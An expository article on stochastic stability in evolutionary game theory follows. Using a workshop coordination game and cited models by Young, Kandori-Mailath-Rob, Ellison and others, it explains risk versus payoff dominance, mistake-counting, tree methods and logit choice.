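# Stochastic stability: how to predict which convention a population of learners will settle on, and why it can be the inefficient one

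## Conventions, coordination games and the two rankings of equilibria

Stochastic stability is a concept in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members keep adjusting to one another. It applies where a population could settle into any of several customs, each of which would hold once everyone followed it. If people sometimes make mistakes, enough mistakes will occasionally coincide to move the population from one custom to another. The stochastically stable custom is the one the population follows almost all of the time when mistakes are rare. In the simplest models, this custom can leave everyone worse off than another they could all have followed.

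Economists usually call such customs conventions. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, takes the term from the philosopher David Lewis and defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". People conform because they expect others to, and that expectation makes it in their own interest to conform. Examples include rules of the road, dress codes and the meanings of words. The idea is much older than game theory. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, traces it to David Hume, who observed that two men rowing a boat pull together without having promised to. A narrower definition is enough for the mathematics: a convention is a state in which everyone in the population plays the same action and no one gains by deviating alone.

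### The running game

Suppose every repair in a workshop needs two specialists, so technicians meet in random pairs and swap half-finished jobs. Each technician can hand over work in two ways. Under A, she writes a full log of her work and starts on her partner's job straight from her partner's log. Under B, she writes no log and inspects the job she receives from scratch.

Two technicians who both play A work quickly and earn 4 each. Two who both play B lose time on inspection and earn 2 each. When one plays A and the other plays B, the A player spends time writing a log but receives none, and earns 0. The B player writes no log but uses the A player's log to speed up the inspection, and earns 3.

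| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A (write logs and rely on them) | 4 | 0 |
| B (inspect everything) | 3 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing her own action alone. This game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. A is the best reply to A because it yields 4 rather than 3, and B is the best reply to B because it yields 2 rather than 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game because the players do best to match and can match in more than one way. The payoffs come from van Damme's (2002) survey *Strategic Equilibrium*, which adapts them from an example by Robert Aumann. Such games are also called stag hunts, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or smaller prey alone.

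How many colleagues must write logs before it pays to write one? Let p be the share of the others who play A. Then A earns 4p on average, and B earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. A is the better choice when

4p > 2 + p, that is, when p > 2/3.

This share of 2/3 is the game's threshold. At exactly 2/3 the two actions give the same payoff, so the game has a third equilibrium, in which each player picks A with probability 2/3. A population will not settle there, because if one or two people switch, one action becomes strictly better and everyone else has a reason to choose it.

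### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Both conventions are self-enforcing, so the equilibrium concept alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, which van Damme's survey explains at length, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in two ways. Both comparisons can be stated for any symmetric game with two actions, A and B. A player who chooses A earns a against A and b against B, and a player who chooses B earns c against A and d against B. Both conventions exist when a > c and d > b.

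The convention that gives everyone the higher payoff is called payoff-dominant, or efficient. A is efficient if a > d, as in the workshop, where a = 4 and d = 2.

Risk dominance concerns what a player stands to lose by being the odd one out. Someone who plays B where everyone else plays A forgoes a − c. Someone who plays A where everyone else plays B forgoes d − b. B is risk-dominant if

d − b > a − c.

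In the running game d − b is 2 and a − c is 1, so B wins by 2 to 1. (Harsanyi and Selten's own definition multiplies the two players' losses together, which gives 4 against 1. In a symmetric game the products always rank the conventions as the single losses do.)

The same condition has two other readings, and both will be useful. Rearranged, it becomes c + d > a + b, which means that B pays more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. In the workshop, B earns 2.5 against such an opponent and A earns 2. The condition also concerns the threshold, which for general payoffs is

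(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

B is risk-dominant exactly when this fraction is above one half, in which case A is the best response only if more than half of the population plays it.

Harsanyi and Selten gave a reason to consider deviation losses even when a payoff of 4 for everybody is available. They showed that risk dominance is the only ranking that meets four conditions. The first is that it must always rank the two equilibria, if only as tied. Second, it must rank them as tied in a symmetric game where the two players want opposite equilibria. Third, making an equilibrium more attractive to some player must never lower its rank. The fourth and most important condition, best-reply invariance, requires the same ranking in any two games where the same beliefs call for the same actions.

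An example shows how much this last condition leaves out. Suppose every technician gets a bonus of 10 whenever her partner plays A, whatever she does herself. The payoffs in the first column rise to 14 and 13, and the A convention now pays seven times as much as the B convention. But the deviation losses are still 1 and 2, so the threshold is still 2/3 and B is still risk-dominant. No technician can earn the bonus by changing her own action, so it gives her no reason to change. Ignoring the gap between the conventions is therefore accurate for a population of learners who each compare the payoffs of their own two actions, and such a population can end up in a convention that all its members would gladly leave together. One may still doubt that a theory of rational choice should ignore a gap of that size.

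Harsanyi and Selten let payoff dominance take precedence when the two rankings conflict, arguing that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality, and so they selected A. van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing. The players would like to trust one another, but Aumann had argued that talking beforehand cannot create trust where it is missing. The reason seems to be that even a technician who intends to play B has an interest in announcing that she will play A, since she earns 3 if her partner writes a log and only 2 if he does not. Her announcement therefore proves nothing. In 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead.

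An argument by Hans Carlsson and van Damme also supports risk dominance, without involving any learning. They replace the payoffs of B with x + 1 against A and x against B, so that x = 2 gives the running game. Each player observes x with a slight error. A player who sees a value clearly below 0 will play A whatever her partner does, and one who sees a value clearly above 3 will play B. A player who sees a value between 0 and 3 but close to either boundary must allow for the chance that her partner saw a value beyond it, and this settles her choice too. The same reasoning extends to values further from the boundaries, until the regions where players choose A and B meet at a single cutoff. A player who observes exactly the cutoff value thinks her partner is equally likely to have seen a higher or lower value, and so equally likely to play A or B. She is indifferent when 4 × ½ = ½ + x, which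 puts the cutoff at x = 3/2. Since x = 2 in the running game, players choose B even when they reason perfectly and know the payoffs almost exactly.

### When the two rankings agree

None of this makes inefficiency a law. Suppose that a technician who skips the log gets nothing useful out of her partner's log either, because the two systems are incompatible:

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
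|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

The loss from deviating alone is now 4 at the A convention and 2 at the B convention, so A is risk-dominant as well as efficient, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The two rankings agree whenever a failure to match gives the same payoff under both actions. In that case b equals c, and the condition d − b > a − c reduces to d > a, so the convention with the higher payoff is also risk-dominant.

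The conflict between the two rankings in the running game thus comes from one entry in the table, the payoff of B against A. With the other three payoffs held fixed, A is risk-dominant when this payoff is below 2, B is risk-dominant when it is above 2, and neither is when it equals 2. An action that keeps most of its value when the partner does something else has an advantage unrelated to how well it works when everyone adopts it.

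Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, proves a broader version for games with any number of players and options in which everyone gets zero unless all choose the same option. If people mostly choose best replies and occasionally err, the conventions favoured in the long run are efficient, in the sense that no other convention would give every party a higher payoff. If several conventions are efficient, the process tends to favour those that leave no group badly off. In Young's example, husbands and wives settle on who controls property. Sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other spouse 1, and joint ownership gives each of them 3. No arrangement is better for both spouses than any other, but joint ownership is the hardest to dislodge, because under sole ownership only a few chance deviations are needed to make it worthwhile for the dissatisfied side to try something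 else. Young warns against taking the example too literally because the model is so simple.

### What rare mistakes add

When the technicians learn without error, every so often one of them looks at what the others are doing and switches to the best reply. If 70 out of 100 technicians write logs at the start, the share is above the threshold, so each one who reconsiders chooses A, and the workshop ends with everyone on A. If 60 do, it ends with everyone on B. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which error-free learning leads to it. In the running example, B's basin is all shares of A below 2/3, and A's basin is all shares above it.

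Once the workshop reaches either convention, it stays there permanently. Learning explains how a convention forms. Young's article on the economics of convention describes this process as the accumulation of many precedents. But which convention forms depends on where the population started, so predicting the outcome requires knowing the history.

Three papers published between 1990 and 1993 changed this by assuming that the mistakes continue. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, proposed a notion of stability for systems under random shocks and distinguished it from two older ideas. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a few mutants cannot displace once the whole population has adopted it. An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Both conventions in the running game pass both tests, so neither test can distinguish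 between them. Each test involves one small disturbance, after which the system has time to recover. If disturbances never stop, several will eventually arrive close together and carry the population over the threshold, so it matters that one convention is easier to upset than the other.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied this thinking to a finite population in which actions that are currently more successful spread and mutations can occur in every period. They found that ongoing mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can last, and that only the risk-dominant equilibrium lasts in symmetric two-action coordination games. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result for players with less information. Each player sees only a sample of what others did in the past, chooses the best reply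 to it and occasionally errs. When errors are very unlikely, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all of the time. In two-by-two games this is essentially the risk-dominant equilibrium, but Young showed that this does not hold for games in general.

The rough reason is that a little over a third of the technicians must switch to B by mistake at about the same time for the population to leave the A convention, while about two thirds must switch to A for it to leave the B convention. If mistakes are rare and independent, the second event is far less likely than the first, and the ratio between their probabilities grows as mistakes become rarer. A "mistake" here is any choice that departs from the learning rule. In the 2015 review, Young lists inattention, experimentation, odd beliefs and payoffs that an observer cannot see among the causes.

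### Where a population goes first, where it spends its time, and how long it stays

Reading the result as a forecast that the workshop will adopt B confuses three questions that can have different answers.

Which convention the population reaches first depends on its starting point and on the basins of attraction. If 100 new technicians each choose by tossing a coin, about half will choose A, and the workshop will almost certainly move to the B convention. If the founder trains all of them to write logs, the workshop starts in the A convention, and best replies keep it there.

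Stochastic stability predicts where a population spends most of its time over an unlimited run. The founder makes no difference to this, because the shares of time do not depend on the start. As mistakes become rare, the share of time spent in the B convention in the running game approaches one. Because the prediction concerns shares of time, a single observation tests it rather poorly. Two workshops that never meet can follow different conventions on the same day, and Young counts such variety among the normal features of these models. For example, the standard treatment for some medical conditions differs markedly between regions of the United States where the procedures cost about the same.

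The long-run result does not predict how long a population will stay in a convention. Young describes long calm periods broken by sudden shifts. Foot binding, for example, was a norm in China for many centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. Rarer mistakes increase the share of time that the workshop spends in B, but they also lengthen its stay in A if it begins there, and the business may well close before it switches. Young notes that the models do not directly determine how quickly a group will converge on a norm in practice, because that depends on how much noise there is in people's responses.

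## Finding the stable convention by counting mistakes

If mistakes are rare and equally likely everywhere, we can work out where a population will spend most of its time by counting how many mistakes it takes to get from one convention to another. This avoids having to simulate millions of periods. The procedure has six steps.

1. List the states, meaning all the ways the population's behaviour can stand at a given moment.
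2. Write down how the population moves between states when nobody errs.
3. Find the states where this movement stops. In the games below, these are the conventions.
4. Let every agent err with the same small probability ε, independently of the others.
5. For each convention, count the fewest mistakes that carry the population into the basin of attraction of another.
6. Compare the counts. With two conventions, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable.

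### Ten technicians

Put ten technicians in the workshop and let each of them work with each of the others once per period, as in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. The state is the number z of technicians who play A, so there are eleven states, from 0 to 10. A technician who plays A has z − 1 other A players among her nine partners, and one who plays B has z. Their average payoffs are therefore

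A: 4(z − 1)/9

B: (3z + 2(9 − z))/9 = (18 + z)/9.

A does better when 4z − 4 > 18 + z, that is, when z > 22/3. Kandori, Mailath and Rob give the critical number for any symmetric two-action game and any population size N. With the payoff letters used earlier (a and b for A against A and B, c and d for B against A and B), it is

z* = (N(d − b) + a − d) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

For the workshop this is (10 × 2 + 2)/3, again 22/3, or about 7.3. If technicians move towards whichever action has been earning more, the workshop ends up on A when it starts with eight or more A players, and on B when it starts with seven or fewer.

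When everyone plays B, eight technicians must switch to A by mistake before learning leads the other two to switch as well. When everyone plays A, three mistaken switches to B are enough, because they leave only seven A players. B is the stochastically stable convention because it takes more mistakes to leave.

Three out of ten is slightly less than the one third that a threshold of 2/3 would suggest, because nobody is her own partner. With seven A players in the workshop, an A player has six of them among her nine partners and a B player has seven, so the B players have slightly better partners. The exact counts also depend on what the technicians compare, though B is the stable convention in every version. If each technician chose a best response to her nine partners, instead of comparing the average earnings of the two actions, the counts would be seven against four when an indifferent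 technician keeps her action, and six against three when she may switch.

To see why the counts settle the matter, suppose that all ten technicians switch at once to the action that did better last period, and that each then plays the opposite action with probability ε. The chance of crossing from A's basin into B's is the chance of at least three errors among ten people. There are 120 ways to pick three people out of ten, so for small ε this is close to 120ε³. The chance of crossing back is the chance of at least eight errors, which is close to 45ε⁸. Over a long history the workshop crosses in each direction equally often, give or take one crossing, and so

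(share of time in A's basin) × 120ε³ ≈ (share of time in B's basin) × 45ε⁸.

The workshop then spends about 8/(3ε⁵) periods in B's basin for every period in A's. The exact ratios, from the full binomial probabilities, are as follows.

| Mistake rate ε | Periods in B's basin per period in A's basin |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 4,100 |
| 0.1 | about 188,000 |
| 0.01 | about 26 billion |

The ratio depends mainly on the difference between the exponents, 8 − 3 = 5, because its effect outweighs fixed factors such as 120 and 45 as ε falls towards zero. A larger workshop widens the difference. With 100 technicians the critical number is 67.3, so leaving B takes 68 mistakes and leaving A takes 33.

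Kandori, Mailath and Rob's theorem generalises this calculation to every symmetric two-action coordination game in which one convention is risk-dominant. In a large enough population, that convention is the only stochastically stable one. The result doesn't require everyone to adjust at once, and it holds whether learning is fast or slow, as long as the action with the higher current payoff gains users.

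The population does have to be large enough. If the payoff of B against A falls from 3 to 1.9, A becomes risk-dominant by the narrow margin of 2.1 to 2. With ten technicians, the critical number is 22/4.1, or about 5.4, so leaving B takes six mistakes and leaving A takes five. B remains stable even though A is now both efficient and risk-dominant, because the small advantage that B players get from not meeting themselves outweighs A's margin. With fifty technicians, leaving A takes 26 mistakes and leaving B takes 25, so A is stable.

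### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob introduced their model with a more favorable case. Ten students in a dormitory each use one of two computer systems. When two students meet, they earn 2 each if both use the better system, 1 each if both use the worse one, and nothing if their systems differ.

The formula gives (10 × 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 11/3, or about 3.7, so once four students have the better system, the others follow. Leaving the worse system therefore takes four mistakes and leaving the better one takes seven, so the efficient convention is stochastically stable. At a mistake rate of 0.1, the dormitory spends about 1,400 periods in the basin of the better system for each period in the basin of the worse one.

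The learning rule, the mistakes and the population size are the same as in the workshop. The outcome differs because the students get nothing from a mismatch under either system, which makes the efficient convention also risk-dominant.

### Stationary distribution, resistance and stochastic stability

Beyond two conventions the method needs exact definitions. A Markov process is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Write P(x, y) for the probability of moving from state x to state y in one period, when agents err at rate ε. The stationary distribution is the list of shares μ(x), adding up to one, that another period of play leaves unchanged:

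μ(y) = Σ μ(x) P(x, y), with the sum taken over all states x.

If mistakes can eventually take the population from any state to any other, exactly one list of shares μ satisfies this equation. As the process runs longer, the share of time the population spends in each state x approaches μ(x), wherever it started. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning*, use the standard name "perturbed Markov process" for the family of processes, one for each mistake rate ε. A state x is stochastically stable if μ(x) approaches a positive number as ε goes to zero.

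When ε is small, the probability of any possible one-period move shrinks in proportion to a power of ε, and the exponent is the number of mistakes the move requires. A move that can happen through learning alone has exponent zero. The resistance from one convention to another is the smallest sum of exponents along any path from the first to the second. In the workshop of ten, the resistance from A to B is 3 and the resistance from B to A is 8.

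*Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a teaching chapter, works through a small example. In every period two people choose between left and right, earning 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. They know only the four choices made in the last two periods, which gives nine states. Each person follows the majority of those four choices, except that with probability ε she picks at random. At ε = 0.1, the process spends 40.39% of its time in the state where all four choices are left, the same share in the state where all four are right, and the rest in the other seven states. At ε = 0.0001, each of the two conventions accounts for 49.99% of the time. Two mistakes are enough to upset either convention, so both are stochastically stable.

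The same chapter shows that a direct computation can mislead. At ε = 0.0001, a society that starts on the left still has a 99.29% chance of being there after a million periods, so someone who stopped the program at that point could conclude that the starting point alone determines the outcome. Wicks and Greenwald warn that computing the stationary distribution for smaller and smaller ε can also be numerically unstable, so that the results seem to approach a wrong limit or none at all. Their exact algorithm avoids this by setting the mistake rate to zero, using the result to merge or remove states while keeping track of their shares, and repeating until only one state remains.

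### More than two conventions

With three or more conventions, comparing how many mistakes it takes to leave each one is no longer enough to identify the stable convention. A convention that is hard to leave may also be hard to reach, and a population may move between two conventions by way of a third. The tree method accounts for both possibilities.

Each convention is a point in a graph. A tree directed to convention x gives every other convention exactly one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows always leads to x. Each arrow's label is the resistance from its tail to its head, and a tree's total is the sum of its labels. A convention's score is the lowest total among all trees directed to it. The conventions with the lowest score are stochastically stable.

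In the workshop example, the only tree directed to B is the arrow from A to B, which requires 3 mistakes. The only tree directed to A requires 8. B is therefore the stable convention, which matches the earlier answer.

The method relies on a fact that holds for all Markov processes with finitely many states and that the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell used systematically. The stationary share of a state x is proportional to a number w(x), which is calculated from the trees that connect all the states and whose arrows lead to x. For each tree, we multiply the transition probabilities along its arrows, and w(x) is the sum of these products over all such trees.

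In a stationary distribution, the flow of probability out of x must equal the flow into x. Adding an arrow from x to another state y to any tree directed to x gives a diagram in which every state has one outgoing arrow and there is exactly one loop, which passes through x. Adding an arrow from y to x to any tree directed to y gives a diagram of the same kind. Every such diagram arises exactly once in each way, since deleting the arrow by which the loop leaves x recovers the tree directed to x, and deleting the arrow by which it enters x recovers the tree directed to y. The two constructions therefore give the same diagrams, with the same total weight. For the first construction, this total is w(x) times the probability of leaving x. For the second, it is the sum, over all states y other than x, of w(y) times the probability of moving from y to x. The numbers w(x) thus satisfy the balance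 condition that defines the stationary distribution.

As ε shrinks, the product for each tree behaves like ε raised to the total number of mistakes along its arrows, so the trees with the fewest mistakes dominate the sum w(x). If the minimum is 20 mistakes for x and 21 for y, the share of y relative to x falls in proportion to ε, and y vanishes in the limit. Young showed that trees over the conventions alone give the same answer as trees over all states, because learning carries the population from every other state to some convention without any mistakes.

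Norman (2003) points out in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that this method reduces to counting mistakes because all mistakes are equally likely. If some mistakes are less likely than others, as under logit choice, the trees still work, but their arrows have different weights.

### Learning from a sample of the past

In Young's model, which he called adaptive play, agents know much less than in the workshop model, where everyone responds to what the whole population is doing now. Each period, one player from each of two large groups plays the game. Each player independently draws k of the last m plays, looks at what members of the other group did in them, and chooses a best reply to that sample. With a small probability she chooses at random instead. A state is now the full record of the last m plays, and a convention is a record in which the same equilibrium occurs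 m times in a row.

Suppose the record of the running game contains only A. A player will consider B once at least a third of her sample is B, so the resistance from A to B is k/3, rounded up to a whole number. If the record contains only B, she will consider A once at least two thirds of her sample is A, so the resistance from B to A is 2k/3, rounded up. With k = 12, the resistances are four and eight. They now depend on the size of the sample instead of the size of the population.

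After the four mistakes, learning completes the switch to B without any further mistakes. Members of one group occasionally draw all four mistaken plays and reply with B. Those replies enter the record, where members of the other group draw them and reply with B in turn, until the last A has dropped out of memory.

Samples must be small relative to memory. The standard sufficient condition is k ≤ m/(L + 2), where L is the largest number of switches needed to reach an equilibrium from any combination of actions, taking the shortest path on which one player at a time switches to a best reply. In the running game L is 1, because when one player chooses A and the other B, a single switch makes them match. A sample of at most a third of the record is then enough, because it leaves room in memory for mismatched players to come to match. Suppose both happen to keep drawing the same k old plays for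 k periods, and their best replies clash. For the next k periods one player draws these new plays and adjusts, while the other must keep drawing the old ones so that her action doesn't change. Memory must hold the old plays, the clashing plays and the adjusting plays together, which takes 3k places.

Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives an example of what can go wrong when players see the whole record. Two players must each choose whether to yield. If exactly one yields, she earns 1 and the other earns √2. Otherwise both earn nothing. Suppose they start from a record in which their choices have always matched. Both see the same past and draw the same conclusion from it, so their choices match forever. (The payoff √2 rules out ties, because the share of past plays in which someone yielded is always a fraction.) With incomplete samples, the two players can see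 different parts of the record and so choose differently.

A sample can also be too small for the counts to differ. In the running game, a player who draws a single past play chooses the best reply to it, so one mistake is enough in either direction. When two conventions are close in strength, rounding can cause ties in larger samples too. Wicks and Greenwald use Young's game about keyboard layouts, in which two people who both use Dvorak earn 5, two who both use QWERTY earn 4, and a mismatch earns 0. With a sample of k plays, leaving Dvorak takes 5k/9 mistakes and leaving QWERTY takes 4k/9, each rounded up. Both counts are three in a sample of five, so they tie. In a sample of nine, leaving Dvorak takes five mistakes and leaving QWERTY takes four, so Dvorak is the stable convention.

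In two-action games, the link between risk dominance and stochastic stability depends on players never drawing the same past play twice in one sample. Adaptive play assumes this, but Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which players may draw repeats. A single mistaken B can then fill an entire sample, so one mistake can move the population from A to B, and likewise from B to A. In the limit, the population spends a positive share of its time in each convention, whichever one is risk dominant.

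### When a third action changes the answer

Learning with mistakes does not always select the risk-dominant convention, though the two-action results have led people to say that it does. Young gave a counterexample with three actions, labelled X, Y and Z here. The table shows what a player earns for each combination of her own action and her partner's.

| Own action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
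|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 5 | 8 |

All three actions can become conventions. Z is the efficient one because it has the highest payoff, and it also risk-dominates X and Y in pairwise comparisons. A player who deviates alone from Z to Y loses 3, while one who deviates alone from Y to Z loses 2. For Z and X, the corresponding losses are 8 and 6.

If players sample 40 plays from a memory of at least 120 and can choose either action in a tie, four counts decide the outcome.

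- From X to Y takes 5 mistakes. A sample of 35 X and 5 Y gives both actions a total of 210.
- From Y to Z takes 16. A sample of 24 Y and 16 Z gives both a total of 248.
- From Z to Y takes 15, and the cheapest way is for people to play X by mistake. A sample of 25 Z and 15 X gives both Z and Y a total of 200.
- Reaching X from either of the other conventions takes at least 34, because Y earns at least 5 against everything and X can match that only if nearly the whole sample is X.

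The tree directed to Y that requires the fewest mistakes has arrows from X to Y and from Z to Y, for a total of 5 + 15 = 20. The best tree directed to Z has arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, for a total of 5 + 16 = 21. (An arrow straight from X to Z would not lower the total, since Z is never a best reply to a sample that contains fewer than 16 plays of Z.) Any tree directed to X requires at least 34 mistakes. The stochastically stable convention is therefore Y, which gives everyone a payoff of 7 when they could have had 8.

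Surprisingly, X affects which convention is stable, even though a population with rare mistakes spends almost no time there. Without X, people could leave the Z convention only by playing Y by mistake. That would take 24 mistakes, while leaving Y would still take 16, so Z would be the stable convention. With X available, Z is easier to leave, because Z earns 5 against someone who plays Y by mistake but nothing against someone who plays X by mistake, while Y earns 5 against X. To predict a convention, one therefore has to know which mistakes people can make, including those that nobody would adopt as a habit.

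The difference between 20 and 21 mistakes is small, but it comes from the payoffs and does not depend on choosing a sample size of 40. In large samples, the two trees require mistakes equal to 50% and 52.5% of the sample size, so the difference grows with the sample.

Drawing every tree soon becomes laborious, since four conventions already allow 16 trees each. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a shortcut that often avoids this work. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of the convention's basin. The coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that is enough to reach the convention from any state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one.

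Y passes this test. Leaving it takes at least 16 mistakes, so its radius is 16. Reaching it takes 5 mistakes from X and 15 from Z, so its coradius is 15. The test uses these two numbers instead of comparing trees. They also give some information about how quickly the population reaches the stable convention, which is a large part of the test's appeal.

Ellison also has a finer test for changes that proceed in steps. Suppose there are three conventions, low, middle and high. Moving up takes 4 mistakes at each step, moving down from the high one takes 6, and moving down from the middle one takes 5. The high convention has a radius of 6 and a coradius of 4 + 4 = 8, so it fails the simple test. But the eight mistakes need not happen at once. After the first four, the population can stay at the middle convention until four more happen together. The modified coradius, whose definition Norman restates,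 therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate convention from the number of mistakes on the path. The middle convention has a radius of 4, so the modified coradius is 8 − 4 = 4. This is below 6, so the high convention is stochastically stable. The tree method also selects the high convention, whose tree takes 8 mistakes, compared with 10 for the middle one and 11 for the low one.

Passing the test is sufficient for stability but not necessary. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* explains why even the modified version does not work for some games. The test may identify no stable set, or only a larger set that contains the stable one. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for stability.

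A weaker form of the slogan holds with any number of actions. An action is ½-dominant if it is the best reply whenever at least half of the other players choose it. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the same as risk dominance, and Ellison shows that a ½-dominant convention is selected in games with more actions too. No action in Young's game is ½-dominant. Y comes closest, but against a population split evenly between Y and Z, it earns 6 while Z earns 6.5.

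## Choosing a model of how agents learn and err

The counts in the workshop are based on the assumptions that technicians err at the same rate however much payoff they lose by it, and that they move towards the action that does better against the whole population. Real agents may do neither. Economists have replaced each assumption while keeping the payoffs the same. B remains stable under some of these changes and A becomes stable under others, so predicting a real population's convention requires some knowledge of how its members learn and what makes them err.

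### When costly mistakes are rarer

Deviating alone costs a technician 2 in the B convention and only 1 in the A convention, so one would expect mistakes to be rarer in B. Logit choice has this property. The economist Lawrence Blume introduced it to the field in 1993. A technician who reconsiders her action chooses A with probability

P(A) = e^(βπ(A)) / (e^(βπ(A)) + e^(βπ(B))),

where π(A) and π(B) are the average payoffs of the two actions against the current population and β measures how sharply she responds to payoffs. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best reply. At β = 2 she errs 12% of the time in the A convention and 1.8% of the time in the B convention.

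Under this rule, when β is large, the probability of a mistake shrinks like e^(−β × loss), where the loss is the payoff the mistake forfeits, so counting mistakes is no longer enough. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) therefore weights each mistake by its loss, and each path from one convention to another by the sum of these losses. When mistakes are equally likely, each has a weight of 1.

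Suppose that the workshop is large, that one technician reconsiders at a time, and that a share p currently plays A. When p is below 2/3, a mistaken switch to A forfeits (2 + p) − 4p, which is 2 − 3p. The first such mistake costs 2, and later ones cost less because there are already some A players to meet. When p is above 2/3, a mistaken switch to B forfeits 3p − 2, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the threshold. Adding up the losses and dividing by the number of technicians gives

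leaving B: ∫ (2 − 3p) dp from 0 to 2/3 = 2/3

leaving A: ∫ (3p − 2) dp from 2/3 to 1 = 1/6.

B is still the stable convention, by a wider margin than before. Leaving B takes twice as many mistakes as leaving A, and agents lose twice as much payoff per mistake on average, so the ratio is now four to one instead of two to one.

A potential function gives the answer more quickly. For each pair of technicians, its value is 1 if both play A, 2 if both play B and 0 if they differ. When either technician switches, this value changes by exactly the amount she gains or loses. If technicians reconsider one at a time, the share of time the workshop spends in any arrangement is proportional to e^(β × total potential) at every β, not only in the limit. With ten technicians who each average their payoffs over nine partners, the total is 10 when everyone plays B and 5 when everyone plays A. The workshop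 therefore spends e^(5β) times as long in the B convention as in the A convention, which is about 148 times at β = 1 and 22,000 times at β = 2. As with risk dominance, the payoff of 4 doesn't affect the result.

The potential is a sum over working pairs, so B has the higher total whoever works with whom. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, notes this consequence of logit choice for any network and contrasts it with a result by Jackson and Watts for equally likely mistakes. In their star-shaped network, one person works with everyone and the others work only with that person. A single error at the centre can switch everyone else to either convention, so either can be stable. With logit choice, B is again the stable convention, because an error at the centre loses more payoff, and is therefore less likely, the more partners that person has.

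Logit choice can also reverse a prediction. In Young's game with the actions X, Y and Z, equally likely mistakes made Y stable although Z pays everyone more, because relatively few mistaken Xs were enough to move people away from Z. But against the Z convention, a mistaken X loses 8 in payoff, while a mistaken Y loses only 3. In a large population under logit choice, the most likely way out of Z is therefore through mistaken Ys, with a total payoff loss of 0.9 per agent, compared with 0.4 for moving from Y to Z. The tree directed to Z now has the smaller total loss, so the efficient convention is stable. With three or more actions, the most likely path generally depends on which mistakes people make as well as how many. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give a condition that makes this path easier to find. If each action's advantage over any other is greatest against people who play that same action,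 then in very large populations the most likely way out of a convention repeats a single kind of mistake.

### Mistake rates that differ between conventions

Logit choice ties the mistake rate to the payoff loss. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let mistake rates vary from state to state in any way. They proved that one can then choose small mistake rates for each state that bring the population's behaviour as close as one likes to any long-run distribution possible without mistakes. Adding mistakes therefore rules out none of these distributions. In the workshop, suitable mistake rates can produce any division of time between A and B.

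Suppose the technicians err at rate ε in B's basin of attraction and at the lower rate ε^a in A's basin, with a above 1. In a large workshop of N technicians, leaving B takes mistakes by two thirds of them, which has a probability of order ε^(2N/3). Leaving A takes mistakes by one third of them, which has a probability of order ε^(aN/3). The two orders are equal at a = 2. If a is greater than 2, A is stable, even though its basin is only half the size of B's. In Bergin and Lipman's own example, the orders are equal at a = 3/2 because the basins are closer in size.

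With ten technicians who all reconsider at once, leaving B takes eight mistakes and leaving A takes three, so the critical exponent is 8/3. Here are the exact figures for an error rate of 0.1 in B's basin.

| Mistake rate in A's basin | Periods in B's basin per period in A's basin |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 188,000 |
| 0.01 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | about 0.3 |

The mistake rate in A's basin has to be far lower than in B's before the prediction changes. If it is always a fixed fraction of the rate in B's basin, such as a hundredth, the limit stays the same because, as Bergin and Lipman point out, constant multiples don't change any resistance. But a real workshop has only one pair of rates, and 0.1 and 0.001 fit both a factor of a hundred and a power of three. B is stable in the limit if the factor stays constant as the rates shrink, and A is if the power does. At the actual rates the workshop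 spends most of its time in A either way, so for practical purposes the rates are more useful to know than the limit.

Bergin and Lipman suggest that people might err less in A if mistakes are really experiments, because nobody has much reason to experiment when everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, while people stuck in the worse convention may hope to find something better. They don't claim that mistakes must work this way. They conclude that a prediction needs an account of why mistakes happen, and that assuming equal error rates is one such account among many.

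### What could make the rates differ

Blume proposed a condition on how people choose. As Newton (2018) describes it in *Building Stable Conventions*, it in effect requires that an agent's chance of switching depend only on her own gain or loss from doing so, in the same way for both actions. Equally likely mistakes, logit choice and probit choice all satisfy it. Under probit choice, the log of a mistake's probability falls with the square of the loss.

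B wins in all these cases because the path out of B includes every loss on the path out of A, plus larger ones. The technicians' losses start at 2 on the way out of B and at 1 on the way out of A, and they fall to 0 at the same steady pace. Leaving B is therefore less likely than leaving A, whatever unlikelihood one assigns to each size of loss. If unlikelihood is the square of the loss, the total per agent is 8/9 for leaving B and 1/9 for leaving A.

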